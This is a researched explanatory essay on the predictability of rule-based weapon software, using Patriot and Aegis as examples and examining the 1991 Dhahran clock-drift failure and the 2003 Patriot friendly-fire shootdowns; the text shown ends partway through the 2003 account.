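# Was hand-coded weapon logic ever predictable in operational practice?

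## What is hand-coded weapon logic, and what would it mean to predict it?

Hand-coded, or "rule-based", weapon logic is the part of a weapon's software whose decision rules engineers wrote out explicitly, usually as thresholds. For example, a rule might treat an object as a missile if it flies above a certain speed, below a certain height and towards the radar. Air defence has relied on such rules for about half a century because an incoming missile leaves a crew very little time. A learned model does comparable work, but machine learning fits its decision rule to data, so no person writes the rule out.

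Researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimate that 89 states operate air defence systems. Bode and Watts's *Meaning-less human control* cites this estimate and catalogues the automation in 28 such systems. Two American systems, Patriot and Aegis, come up often in the debate over autonomous weapons. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) points out that both can, under defined conditions, select and engage targets without a person firing each shot.

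Patriot is the U.S. Army's truck-borne air defence missile system. A battery has a radar, a control station with two operator consoles, a power plant, a set of antenna masts and up to eight launchers. The Army field manual *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987) calls it the first "fully automated, software-driven" American air defence artillery weapon. The Army first fielded it in January 1984, and upgrades from 1988 onwards added a limited ability to hit short-range ballistic missiles (John Hawley, *Patriot Wars*, 2017). Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who has worked with the system for more than 35 years.

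Aegis does a similar job aboard cruisers and destroyers. The Navy first deployed it on USS Ticonderoga in 1983 (Watermolen, 2025, *The shield of the fleet*). Its radar can follow more than 100 targets at once, and the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes the system's core as a computer-based "command and decision element".

In principle, an engineer could read the rules of either system before any battle and work out what the weapon would do. The question is whether anyone ever did so early and accurately enough for it to help.

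### From radar echo to launch

A computer steers the Patriot radar's beam electronically, without rotating the antenna, so one radar can search the sky, follow targets and guide missiles. The Aegis radar works the same way, with four fixed faces. By contrast, FAS's *AN/SPY-1 Radar* explains that a conventional rotating radar's beam hits a target once per turn, and that each engagement needs a separate tracking radar.

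A single radar echo gives little more than a position. The software works out which successive echoes belong to the same object and opens a track, which is a running record with a number, a position, a speed and, later, an identity. It calculates speed, heading and rate of descent from successive positions, so errors in the positions carry over into all three. Aegis also merges data from several sensors into one track file. A track can exist without any object behind it, for example because of interference between radars.

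The system then classifies the track as an aircraft, a ballistic missile, or an anti-radiation missile, which homes on radar emissions and so threatens the battery's own radar. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 study from a Georgetown University research centre, reports that the Army warned crews in 2002 guidance that they would have very limited time to decide once the system had classified a target as a ballistic missile.

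The system separately judges whose object it is by using IFF ("identification friend or foe"), a coded radio query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically. A correct answer is strong evidence of a friend, but silence is much weaker evidence of an enemy because a transponder can fail or carry the wrong code. CSET quotes a 1991 Navy training manual that warned crews the IFF equipment might be malfunctioning, but still told them they had to assume an enemy if time was short and no correct response came.

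Crews can assign identities to tracks by hand or let the software do it. On Aegis, they switch on sets of rules that the Navy calls doctrines. One doctrine sends IFF queries automatically within a chosen area. Another assigns an identity based on location, speed, course and IFF response, and a third removes tracks from the display if they match the criteria for clutter such as weather. Patriot has an automatic identification mode that assigns identities in much the same way. The battalion's operations staff prepares the tactical data that crews use to initialise Patriot's computers. The logic in force on a given day therefore consists of the code plus settings that can't be learned from the code alone.

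Then an operator or the software has to decide whether to fire. In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, the software ranks the threats and an operator must authorise any launch. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. Aegis has close equivalents in its "Auto SM" and "Auto-Special" doctrines. Engineers call the operator's role in automatic mode supervisory control, meaning that the person sets goals, watches and intervenes. Hawley argues that Patriot gave operators few points at which to intervene, because its automatic mode was mostly all-or-none. One of the contractor's engineers told him that Patriot's engagement algorithms came from Safeguard, an early-1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where far less traffic could be confused with a target.

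The last steps are automatic, though an operator can still abort the missile in flight. The weapon control computer sends a launch command by cable or radio, the radar picks up the departing missile, and a two-way data link opens between them. The U.S. Army's *Patriot Air Defense System*, a later manual chapter, describes how the computer steers the missile near the target, where its own seeker acquires the target and a proximity fuse sets off the warhead. On an Aegis ship, the whole sequence from detection to firing can take seconds.

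### An invented rule

A readable rule is easiest to see in the classification step. The following rule is invented, and its numbers describe no real weapon. It classifies a track as "anti-radiation missile" if all four conditions hold, and as "aircraft" otherwise.

| Measured quantity | Condition | Track A: a missile | Track B: a descending jet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | above 250 m/s | 650 m/s | 270 m/s |
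| Angle of descent | steeper than 10° | 25° | 12° |
| Course | within 5° of the line to the radar | 1° | 3° |
| Height | below 8,000 m | 6,000 m | 5,000 m |

Track A is an anti-radiation missile, and the rule classifies it correctly. Track B is a friendly fighter returning at high speed to an airfield just behind the battery. It also meets all four conditions, so the rule puts it in the same class. If its transponder answers the IFF query, the system marks it as a friend and does not fire. If the transponder has failed and the battery is in automatic mode, the battery will fire on the fighter unless an operator notices the error and stops it in time.

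If the pilot had flown at 240 m/s, the same rule would have classified the jet as an aircraft. An engineer could raise the speed threshold to 400 m/s and spare this pilot. But a missile that had burned its fuel and slowed to 380 m/s would then be classified as an aircraft and reach the radar. Hawley calls such algorithms "brittle", meaning that they cannot reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations.

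The code in this example meets its specification, so checking one against the other would find no fault. The mistake is in the specification, whose writers did not think of fast jets descending towards the battery. Software engineers call this a requirements error, as opposed to a coding error.

A learned model would use the same four measurements and probably others. Its builders would collect thousands of recorded or simulated tracks, label each with its true type, and run a training procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs mostly match the labels. For a new track, the model would produce a score, such as 0.93 for "anti-radiation missile". A person would still have to choose the score above which the system treats the track as a missile, so even a learned classifier usually includes one hand-written threshold.

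Such a model might handle the descending jet worse than the invented rule does, or better if its training data contained many descending jets. Nobody could open the file and find the line with 250 m/s in it, so engineers would have to run many variants of the track through the model and map the results to learn where the output changes from aircraft to missile. One weapon can also use both kinds of software. Watermolen reports that machine learning now helps Aegis filter environmental noise out of its radar data.

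### Four properties in one word

People commonly claim that written rules make a weapon predictable and that learned models make it unpredictable. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) contrasts learned models with "deterministic software". In *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI into Weapons* (2026), Cummings warns of non-determinism in generative AI. PAX's *Increasing Complexity* (2023) says that fixed, simple target profiles help operators understand what might trigger force.

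These arguments touch on at least four properties, and a weapon can have some of them without the others.

Software is deterministic if it always gives the same output for the same inputs and internal state. The invented rule is deterministic. A trained classifier usually is too, once its builders have frozen its internal numbers. The non-determinism that Cummings describes concerns generative and agentic AI, a narrower group. Determinism therefore does not distinguish hand-coded logic from learned models in general. It also has a drawback, because identical software repeats identical mistakes. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) says that autonomous machines with the same design and training are likely to share failure modes and may all fail at once.

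Inspectability means that someone with access and time can read the rules and trace why an output follows from an input. Hand-coded logic has a real advantage here, but access can be restricted. Even the 1987 Patriot manual, which explains how to operate the system and contains no code, was restricted to U.S. government agencies until the Army cleared it for public release in 1994. Having the code may not be enough either. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) notes that it is not yet clear how far inspectable code can prevent hidden interactions in highly autonomous systems, although many people regard it as a robust safeguard.

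On a test range, engineers learn to predict a system by observing how it responds to known inputs. Aegis is tested in desktop simulations, at land-based sites, in linked tests across several facilities and in live trials at sea. After enough testing, engineers can say with some confidence what the system will do in situations like the ones they staged. But an enemy, or a friendly pilot with a broken transponder, can create situations they didn't stage. Holland Michel (2021) warns in *Known Unknowns* that autonomous systems cannot always be expected to perform in real use exactly as they did in testing.

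Operational predictability is how well people can say in advance what a weapon will do under real conditions of use. It depends on both the rules and the inputs they receive. The descending jet in the earlier example covers 540 metres in two seconds and loses about 112 metres of height, so its true descent angle is 12°. If each of the two height readings can be wrong by up to 20 metres, the measured loss can be anywhere from 72 to 152 metres, and the computed angle anywhere from roughly 8° to 16°. Because the threshold is 10°, the same flight can be classified as a missile or an aircraft, even though the rule is deterministic and short enough to memorise.

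A weapon can be predictable and still be wrong. *Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues, 2022) defines predictability as the degree to which one can answer the question of what a system will do, and the definition covers wrong outcomes as well as right ones. A battery that misclassified every diving jet would be highly predictable to a crew that knew of the fault, and they could keep it out of automatic mode whenever friendly jets were nearby.

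Arthur Holland Michel drew a related distinction between three kinds of predictability in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). *Mystery Machines* (2020), UNIDIR's announcement of the study, cites as the reason "significant ambiguity" over what it means for an intelligent system to be predictable.

- Technical predictability is the degree to which a system's performance stays consistent with its performance in testing or earlier use.
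- Operational predictability, in his sense, is the degree to which people can anticipate the system's specific actions. Some unpredictability remains here even if nothing malfunctions, because people build autonomous systems to deal with situations that the operators cannot foresee in detail.
- Predictability of effects is the degree to which people can anticipate the consequences of using the system.

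A weapon can do well on the first kind of predictability and badly on the second. Suppose the invented rule misclassified one track in a thousand during trials and keeps exactly that rate in war. Its technical predictability is then excellent. If the battery handles 5,000 tracks in a campaign, its commander should expect about five misclassifications but won't know in advance which five. Whether one of them is a drone or a passenger airliner, and how the other side responds, belongs to the third kind. Operational predictability in the broader sense, meaning what people can say in advance about a weapon in real use, covers both the error rate and the individual actions.

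Predictability also depends on who is predicting. Spazian and colleagues summarise the 2020 study as finding that predictability changes and cannot be measured universally, because it depends on people's capacity to understand the system and on the system's environment. The engineer who wrote a rule may find obvious the same weapon behaviour that baffles the lieutenant at the console.

### Foreseeable, foreseen, acted on

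After an accident almost any fault looks obvious, so it helps to grade how much warning there really was.

A fault was *foreseeable* if somebody could have found it beforehand by reading the rules, doing some arithmetic or running a test that was feasible at the time. The flaw in the invented rule was easily foreseeable, since anyone who knew the speeds and angles at which jets descend could have compared them with the table.

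A failure was *foreseen* if somebody actually identified it beforehand, and the best evidence is a document from before the event. The warning also has to be reasonably specific. Holland Michel holds that autonomous systems are liable to inevitable failures that are impossible to anticipate. If so, anyone could truthfully warn at any time that something will go wrong, but the crew could not have learned from such a warning which aircraft to worry about. They could have learned it from a memo stating that the software may mistake descending jets for anti-radiation missiles.

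A fault was *acted on* if the finding changed the system or its use in time. Engineers might rewrite the rule, or commanders might forbid automatic mode near a friendly airfield. A workaround also counts. Nicholas Fronzo, who directs the Aegis programme at the Navy's Dahlgren laboratory, told Watermolen that the fleet hears about known defects so that operators can "prepare and work around them". If the memo about descending jets is merely filed, the fault was foreseen but not acted on.

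## Why can fixed, readable rules still surprise the people who use them?

A reader can check the invented anti-radiation rule against a descending jet in a minute because it has only four conditions. Real weapon software is much larger. In *Deadly Round-Off Error*, Saǧlam (2016) puts the source code of Patriot's weapon control computer in 1991 at more than a million lines. An engineer who read 1,000 lines every day would need almost three years to read it once.

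Software can follow its rules exactly and still surprise its users, for four main reasons. It can encounter more situations than anyone can test, its requirements can be wrong, people can use it in ways its designers did not expect, and parts that work correctly on their own can fail when combined. All four contributed to the failure of a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, on 25 February 1991, when an Iraqi missile killed 28 American soldiers.

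### Too many situations to test

David Parnas, a computer scientist who had worked for more than eight years on real-time software for military aircraft, set out the basic problem in 1985. That June he resigned from a panel advising the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles, because he believed nobody could make the shield's software trustworthy. He attached eight short essays explaining why.

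Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, starts from a difference between software and older kinds of engineering. Engineers can describe a steel beam with continuous functions, so a small change in the load always produces a small change in the sag. If they measure the sag at nine tonnes and at eleven, they know roughly what it will be at ten. Software lacks this continuity. The invented rule classifies a diving jet as an aircraft at 249 m/s and as a missile at 251 m/s. Tests at 200 m/s and 240 m/s would both give the right answer without revealing the jump.

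Before digital computers, engineers built switching systems with so few states that they could test every one. Computer hardware has vastly more states, but it consists of many copies of small circuits, and engineers can test each kind of circuit exhaustively. Software also has a huge number of states, but programmers seldom have a reason to write the same code thousands of times, so it lacks the repetition that makes hardware manageable.

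A weapon's computer has too many possible states to test them all. Patriot's computer in 1991 used 24-bit registers, which are small temporary stores for numbers. Each could hold 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, different values, so two together had about 281 trillion combinations. Testing all of those at a thousand a second would take roughly 8,900 years, and a weapon's computer has more than two registers, as well as memory.

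A battery's computer receives radar echoes, IFF replies, messages from other units and commands from its operators, and the order in which they arrive adds to the number of possible cases. Parnas points out that nobody can predict the sequence of the computer's actions without being able to predict the sequence of outside events. The software is still deterministic, but its internal state depends on everything that has happened since startup, and no test team can work through every possible history.

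### What a clean test record can show

Testers therefore work with a sample, and statistics limit what a sample can prove. Suppose that each trial has the same small probability *p* of failing and that the trials are independent. The chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

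(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so after *n* trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate *p* is below about 3/*n*. Thirty test firings without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10%. Three thousand such trials lower the bound to one in a thousand, and showing a rate below one in a million takes about three million. At one trial a minute, day and night, that is 5.7 years of testing. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million trials.

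In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center used the same formula to ask whether testing could ever establish the reliability that builders of flight controls aim for. Their main example is a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testing one copy continuously would take an average of 1.14 million years to produce one failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

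Finding and fixing bugs does not solve this problem. Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment in which researchers removed a program's bugs one at a time. The program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on fewer than one in a thousand after the sixth. If the trend continued, it would meet the one-in-a-billion target after 23 repairs. But each remaining bug causes failures more rarely than the last, so testers would need about 340,000 years to find the 23rd.

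An air defence battery does not need to be that reliable. If its commander could accept one misclassified track in a thousand, about 3,000 error-free trials would be enough, and a simulator might run them in a day. The number of trials is therefore often a smaller obstacle for weapons than for airliners. Specialists disagree somewhat about the limits of such estimates. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* concludes that the levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". Ashmore's *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), written at Britain's defence laboratory, shows that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though he doubts it is practical in every case.

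The harder condition to meet is that the bound holds only if testers draw their cases from the same mixture of situations that the weapon will meet in use. If descending friendly jets make up 2% of tracks in a campaign and none of the tracks in the simulator, a clean record is no evidence of how the weapon will handle them. Butler and Finelli add in a footnote that their formula assumes a constant probability of failure over time, an assumption that matters a great deal at Dhahran. If the probability changes as the system runs, testers have to put the system into the state it would have after one hour, ten hours or a hundred hours, and test each state separately. Three million clean trials on computers that had all been running for less than two hours would not cover the hundredth hour.

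### Requirements errors

The flaw in the invented rule was a requirements error. In *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (1993), Robyn Lutz studied how common such errors are by examining the faults that engineers found while testing the software of two NASA spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo. She counted 87 errors on Voyager and 122 on Galileo that could have had significant or catastrophic effects. For each, she asked what was wrong in the program, what human mistake had caused it, and what weakness in the project had made that mistake likely.

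In about half of the cases (52% on Voyager and 47% on Galileo), the software contained the right function but carried it out wrongly, usually because the developers had not recognised or understood a requirement. Nearly half of the safety-related errors of this kind involved a missing requirement. Errors without safety consequences more often came from the design phase. Lutz also found that 73% of faults in conditions, which were nearly always wrong values for limits, were safety-related. Weapon classification rules consist largely of such limits.

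A missing requirement is hard to find by reading code because no line corresponds to it. Parnas noted that even a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification doesn't show that the specification is right. He also thought that engineers who haven't built a similar system before often can't settle the requirements until they have a working one to try out. Two decades later, Lutz and Mikulski (2004) found in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* that spacecraft teams were still discovering requirements "into deployment and beyond".

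The spacecraft teams' testing caught Lutz's 209 errors late, but before the software went into use. For errors that got through, a newer paper by Lorraine Prokop, NASA's technical fellow for software, provides evidence. *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* covers 55 incidents between 1962 and 2023, most of them in spacecraft, rockets, aircraft and missiles. In 40% of them, the problem was missing code, usually because nobody had anticipated the situation. Only 16% to 18% were ordinary programming mistakes (the abstract and the results section give different figures). In 85% of the incidents, the software kept running and produced wrong output, which is harder to notice than a crash.

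Prokop's teams made these judgements with hindsight and looked only at incidents, so their figures do not show how often software fails per hour of use. But if two incidents in five come from missing code, a reader who checks every existing line will miss those omissions unless they also know what situations the system will face.

The natural remedy is to add a rule for each new situation, but this can make the program harder to predict. Parnas warned about this in his 1985 essay on artificial intelligence, a term that then often meant programs built from experts' rules of thumb. Their builders added a rule each time they met a case that the existing rules did not handle, and he found that the result was usually a program "whose behavior is poorly understood and hard to predict". He was criticising a particular school of programming, and well-structured weapon software need not grow that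 way. But his warning applies to any classifier that engineers extend by adding exceptions, because it becomes steadily harder to work out how the exceptions combine, even though each one is readable.

### Wrong assumptions about use

Some requirements are right when engineers write them and become wrong later. Parnas observed that nobody can write fire-control software without making assumptions about the enemy's weapons. Engineers use these assumptions to choose how the software recognises a target, how often it samples the radar data and how it filters out noise. If the assumptions turn out to be wrong, or the enemy changes its weapons on the day of battle, the software is likely to contain "subtle but fatal errors".

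The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, in 1996, is a civilian example. As Easterbrook (2005) explains in a lecture, its builders reused guidance software from the smaller Ariane 4 and thought it unwise to change software that had worked well. One number in that software could in theory grow too large for its storage space. Engineers had analysed Ariane 4's flight and concluded that this was physically impossible, so they saved processor time by leaving out the code to handle it. Their analysis was correct for Ariane 4, but on Ariane 5 the number overflowed, and the rocket began to break up 33 seconds after launch.

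Something similar happened on the F-22 fighter's first deployment in 2007. When the jets crossed the International Date Line, their computers crashed and the pilots lost navigation and communications. Prokop wonders whether a requirement to consider the date line would have been realistic, or whether it would have been better to test the aircraft the way pilots were going to fly it.

The people who know most about how weapons are used are often far from the people who write the software. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on how the American armed forces acquire software, blames this distance for several accidents, including the Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003. Contractors typically fix the requirements first and then design, code and test in sequence, so operators see the system only when it is too late to change much. The article also cites work by Rebecca Slayton showing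 that missile defence systems need very different software settings in field tests and in real use. If so, a successful field test is weaker evidence of how a system will perform in combat than it appears to be.

In Parnas's experience, armed forces dealt with this by correcting software in the field. Programmers travelled to Navy ships by helicopter, and people working on truck-mounted computers in Vietnam left debugging notes on the truck walls. He thought that software became reliable only through such corrections and that a nuclear war would leave no time for them. This was one of his main reasons for rejecting the missile shield. The Eastport Study Group's *A Report to the Director, Strategic Defense Initiative Organization* (1986), written by a panel from industry, government and universities, concluded instead that the computing and software for such a shield were within reach. The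 dispute has limited bearing on Patriot, which armies can test and correct between engagements. The Army changed Patriot's software six times during the 1991 war.

### Parts that pass their checks separately

Large programs are made of modules that different people write and test. This makes each module easier to understand, but the number of combinations of settings grows much faster than the number of modules. Ten modules with ten settings each have 100 individual settings to test but ten billion combinations. Parnas thought that even well-organised software surprises people because they cannot grasp all the conditions that arise when components interact. He expected the difficulty to increase with the number of subsystems that teams can modify independently.

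His example is a Space Shuttle flight that could not start because a wrong combination of sequences occurred among its computers. Prokop's collection includes the first Shuttle launch in 1981, which controllers called off when the computers failed to synchronise. Ariane 5 also had an interaction fault. When its guidance unit failed, it sent a diagnostic message that the main flight computer read as flight data. The computer then swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

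Lutz found that when software interacted wrongly with other parts of a spacecraft, the cause was overwhelmingly poor communication between teams, often between the programmers and the systems engineers, and seldom a misunderstanding within one team. Typically nobody had written down how a piece of hardware behaved, or nobody had told the programmers about a change. A reviewer who reads only one team's code will not see the problem, because the code may be consistent with what that team believed.

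### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

On the evening of 25 February 1991, in the last days of the Gulf War, Iraq fired a Scud ballistic missile at Dhahran. It hit a barracks, killing 28 American soldiers and wounding 98. Alpha Battery, the Patriot unit covering the area, did not fire. Its crew was expecting the missile because another unit had tracked it, but it never appeared on their screens.

Congress asked its audit office, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), to investigate. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) explains that engineers had designed Patriot for use in Europe against aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about Mach 2. Crews were supposed to move often to avoid detection and operate for only a few hours at each site. In the Gulf, the Army put the batteries in fixed positions to protect airfields, ports and cities against Scuds, which fly at about Mach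 5. By 25 February, Alpha Battery's computer had been running continuously for more than 100 hours.

The fault was in how Patriot confirms a target. When the radar first detects something that looks like a Scud, the computer uses the object's speed and the time of the detection to predict where it will be a moment later. It then processes only the echoes from inside the range gate, a window around that predicted point. If the object appears there, the system accepts it as a Scud and keeps tracking it. If nothing appears, the system treats the first detection as a false alarm and drops it.

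The prediction depends on time, which Patriot measured by counting tenths of a second from startup. The computer multiplied this count by 0.1 to convert it to seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimal. Its binary digits begin 0.0001100110011 and repeat forever. Skeel worked out in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (July 1992) that the 24-bit register kept the first 23 digits after the point and dropped the rest.

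Twenty-three binary digits can express multiples of 1/8,388,608. One tenth equals 838,860.8 of these units, but the register held 838,860. The stored value was therefore about 0.0999999046, which Skeel writes as 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰). The clock ticked ten times a second, and with each tick the computer's time fell about 0.000000095 seconds further behind.

| Time since start-up | Clock ticks | Clock error | Shift of the range gate | Shift as a share of the gate |
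|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 36,000 | 0.0034 s | 7 m | about 2.5% |
| 8 hours | 288,000 | 0.0275 s | 55 m | 20% |
| 20 hours | 720,000 | 0.0687 s | 137 m | 50% |
| 100 hours | 3,600,000 | 0.3433 s | 687 m | 250% |

The errors and distances in the table come from GAO. If 55 metres is 20% of the gate, the whole gate is about 275 metres deep, and a target that should be in the middle reaches the edge after a shift of about 137 metres. This agrees with the Patriot Project Office's statement to the auditors that the system stops tracking a Scud once the shift reaches 50%. GAO's distances are based on a target speed of about 2,000 metres a second. At the 3,750 miles an hour that GAO elsewhere gives for a Scud, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres, still far outside the gate.

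### Why the errors did not cancel

Skeel noticed that the rounding error alone cannot explain the failure. To predict a missile's movement, the computer needs only the time between two radar pulses. If rounding makes both pulse times 0.0001% too small, the difference between them is also just 0.0001% too small. For pulses one second apart, the error would be about a millionth of a second however long the system had been on, and a Scud travels about two millimetres in that time.

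Skeel inquired further and learned that programmers had written the Patriot software in assembly language about twenty years earlier, for slower targets. They modified it to cope with ballistic missiles when Patriot went to the Gulf, and at some point they added a routine that converted clock time more accurately. The program needed this routine in about half a dozen places, but the programmers did not insert it in all of them. As a result, the computer could use the old conversion for the time of one pulse and the new conversion for the time of the other.

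Suppose the first pulse comes exactly 100 hours after start-up, at 360,000.00 seconds, and the second a tenth of a second later. The old conversion gives about 359,999.66 for the first pulse, and the new one gives 360,000.10 for the second. The computer subtracts and gets 0.44 seconds instead of 0.10, so it looks for the Scud more than half a kilometre further along its path than it is.

Skeel does not name the person who told him about the missing calls, and GAO's auditors did not mention them, but his account fits the figures. Without some such mismatch, the errors would have cancelled and there would have been no shift to measure. His account also implies that the dangerous part of the fault was at most a few months old. The rounding had been in the program for about two decades and was nearly harmless until someone improved the arithmetic in only some places. Saǧlam, drawing on congressional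 hearings, reports that the Army and the manufacturer, Raytheon, assessed and incorporated one of the 1990 changes for intercepting Scuds in less than a week.

In a later analysis, *Causal Analysis of the 1991 Patriot Missile System Failure*, Ladkin (2015) worked from GAO's account and identified two design faults. The software stored time in an unsuitable format, and it used time since start-up when a shorter interval would have served. Correcting either fault would have prevented the failure. He also noticed that GAO's report doesn't mention a limit on running time in the system's requirements, although everyone involved expected running times to be short. A written limit of, say, eight hours would have given testers a boundary to check and crews a reason to restart the system.

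Prokop classes Dhahran as an ordinary programming error rather than a case of missing code, which is fair as far as the arithmetic goes. But the error did harm only because the batteries had stopped moving, the requirements apparently set no limit on running time, and nobody had tested the system at 100 hours of running. A crew could have cleared the error in 60 to 90 seconds by restarting the system, which resets the clock to zero. Of the 47 incidents in Prokop's collection in which software produced wrong output, this is the only one that a restart would have fixed.

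### Two weeks of warning

The Army learned of the problem on 11 February, fourteen days before the attack. Israeli crews had connected data recorders to the Patriot batteries they controlled, and the recordings showed that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours of continuous running. Patriot had no built-in recorder, and American commanders chose not to use the portable ones they had because they feared that a recorder might shut the system down unexpectedly. According to Saǧlam, the Army had 14 recorders for 26 batteries in Saudi Arabia and Israel.

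Engineers at the Patriot Project Office in Huntsville, Alabama, analysed the data, confirmed a loss of accuracy and released corrected software on 16 February. They did not work out how long a battery could run before it lost its targets altogether. The calculation was easy because the shift grows in proportion to time, so 20% after eight hours means 50% after twenty. Officials there believed that the Israeli case was unusual and that other crews were not running their systems for eight hours or more at a time.

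According to GAO, the office warned Patriot users on 21 February that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and offset the target, and told them that improved software was on its way. It did not specify how long was too long, because officials presumed that nobody would run a battery for long enough to lose a target. Alpha Battery's crew therefore had no figure to compare with their own running time.

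The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), an earlier newspaper report based on internal Army documents that the Associated Press had obtained, says instead that the Army sent operators no alert because its technicians considered the problem minor. GAO's account of a message is probably right, because GAO investigated for longer and interviewed the officials responsible. Both accounts agree on the most important point for the crew, that nobody told them to restart the computer every few hours.

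Cassettes carrying the corrected software left the United States on 23 February, without the highest delivery priority, and reached Riyadh the next day. The Scud struck on 25 February, a day before the software arrived in Dhahran. Officials blamed the delay on the difficulty of arranging air and ground transport in wartime. Installing the software would have taken the battery out of action for another hour or two.

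Alpha Battery recorded no data, and the Army's investigators concluded that they would never be certain of the exact cause of the failure, though they thought the clock error was the most likely one. GAO, whose auditors examined the relevant machine instructions and repeated the key calculations, was more definite. A battalion commander who watched the attack on a monitor saw that Alpha's radar was not tracking the missile, which fits the clock error. It is less certain that a working battery would have saved the barracks. Skeel mentions serious doubts that Patriot could hit Scuds at all.

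By the three grades used for warnings, the fault was clearly foreseeable. Anyone who knew the stored value of one tenth and the two ways of converting time could have calculated the drift by hand. The Army also foresaw the specific fault, since its engineers knew the symptom, cause and remedy at least nine days before the attack. But they underestimated its severity, treating a fault that would leave a battery unable to track its targets within a day as a modest loss of accuracy. They acted on the finding by writing a correction and sending a message, but neither was timely or precise enough to help Alpha Battery.

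*Machine Failing* concludes that Dhahran was not a "normal accident", the term in organisational theory for an unavoidable failure in a complex, tightly connected system. The engineers understood the cause and had a correction ready, but they did not know how crews were using the weapon. This is a fair reading of the two weeks before the attack, though it explains less well how the mismatched conversions got into the software.

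The warning came from using the weapon. Nobody is known to have found the fault by reading the code before the Israeli recordings arrived, even though its maintainers had the code and were changing it at the time. A search for every place where the program converted clock time would have exposed the missing calls, but no one had a reason to look. Once the engineers had a symptom to explain, readable code helped a great deal. They went from the Israeli data to a released correction in five days, and they understood the cause well enough to predict when any battery would become unable to track targets, provided they knew how long it had been switched on.

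After the war, the Army ran an endurance test to check whether long running times caused other problems. Before the war, a one-day continuous test of the modified software, ending with a simulated Scud, would have revealed the fault.

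## Were the faults behind the 2003 Patriot shootdowns known before the war?

American Patriot batteries shot down two allied jets during the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, killing three airmen. A third jet fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to it. Three faults contributed to the shootdowns: the software classified a descending bomber as an anti-radiation missile, radars placed close together produced false missile tracks, and IFF failed to identify friendly aircraft. People in or around the Army knew something about each fault before the shootdowns, but hardly any of that knowledge reached the crews in a usable form.

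### The three incidents

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The second had just begun its descent and was at about 18,000 feet when a Patriot missile hit it, killing the pilot and navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF Board of Inquiry. British documents date the accident to 22 March because they use Greenwich time.

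The battery's crew were watching for ballistic missiles when the symbol for an anti-radiation missile appeared on their screen, apparently coming straight at them. The system sent an IFF query and received no answer. The crew fired in self-defence, which the rules of engagement allowed against anti-radiation missiles.

They had little other information because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and they could not see the wider picture of friendly air traffic. The British inquiry found that they had about a minute to decide, and that the software would probably have reclassified the jet if they had waited, because its flight path was changing. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the decision time at less than ten seconds. The two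 figures may refer to different intervals.

The inquiry found that the Tornado's crew had followed the published speed and height procedures and had not switched off their IFF. Some early accounts had blamed the dead airmen, including Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, which repeated a report that the Tornado had missed the zone set aside for returning aircraft. UPI (2003) reported that a British commander, Group Captain Simon Dobb, told his crews that the Americans had revised Patriot's rules of engagement and that there was now "no danger of inadvertent engagement".

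The next incident came a day or two later. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* dates it to 24 March, and CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?* to 25 March. South of Najaf, a ground radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot took it for an enemy system and fired an anti-radiation missile, the type of weapon that the battery in the earlier incident had mistaken a friendly jet for. The missile disabled a Patriot battery but injured no one. The battery's crew had reportedly taken cover from artillery fire and left the system in automatic mode.

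After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look at every target before a launch. They had the batteries put their launchers on standby, so the software could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready status. On 2 April a ballistic missile track appeared, and the tactical director at the battalion's command post gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and only the standby status had kept them from firing, so the first available launcher fired.

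There was no ballistic missile. The interceptor switched on its own seeker near where the target should have been and found a Navy F/A-18 flown by Lieutenant Nathan White, who was returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew for certain what they had hit.

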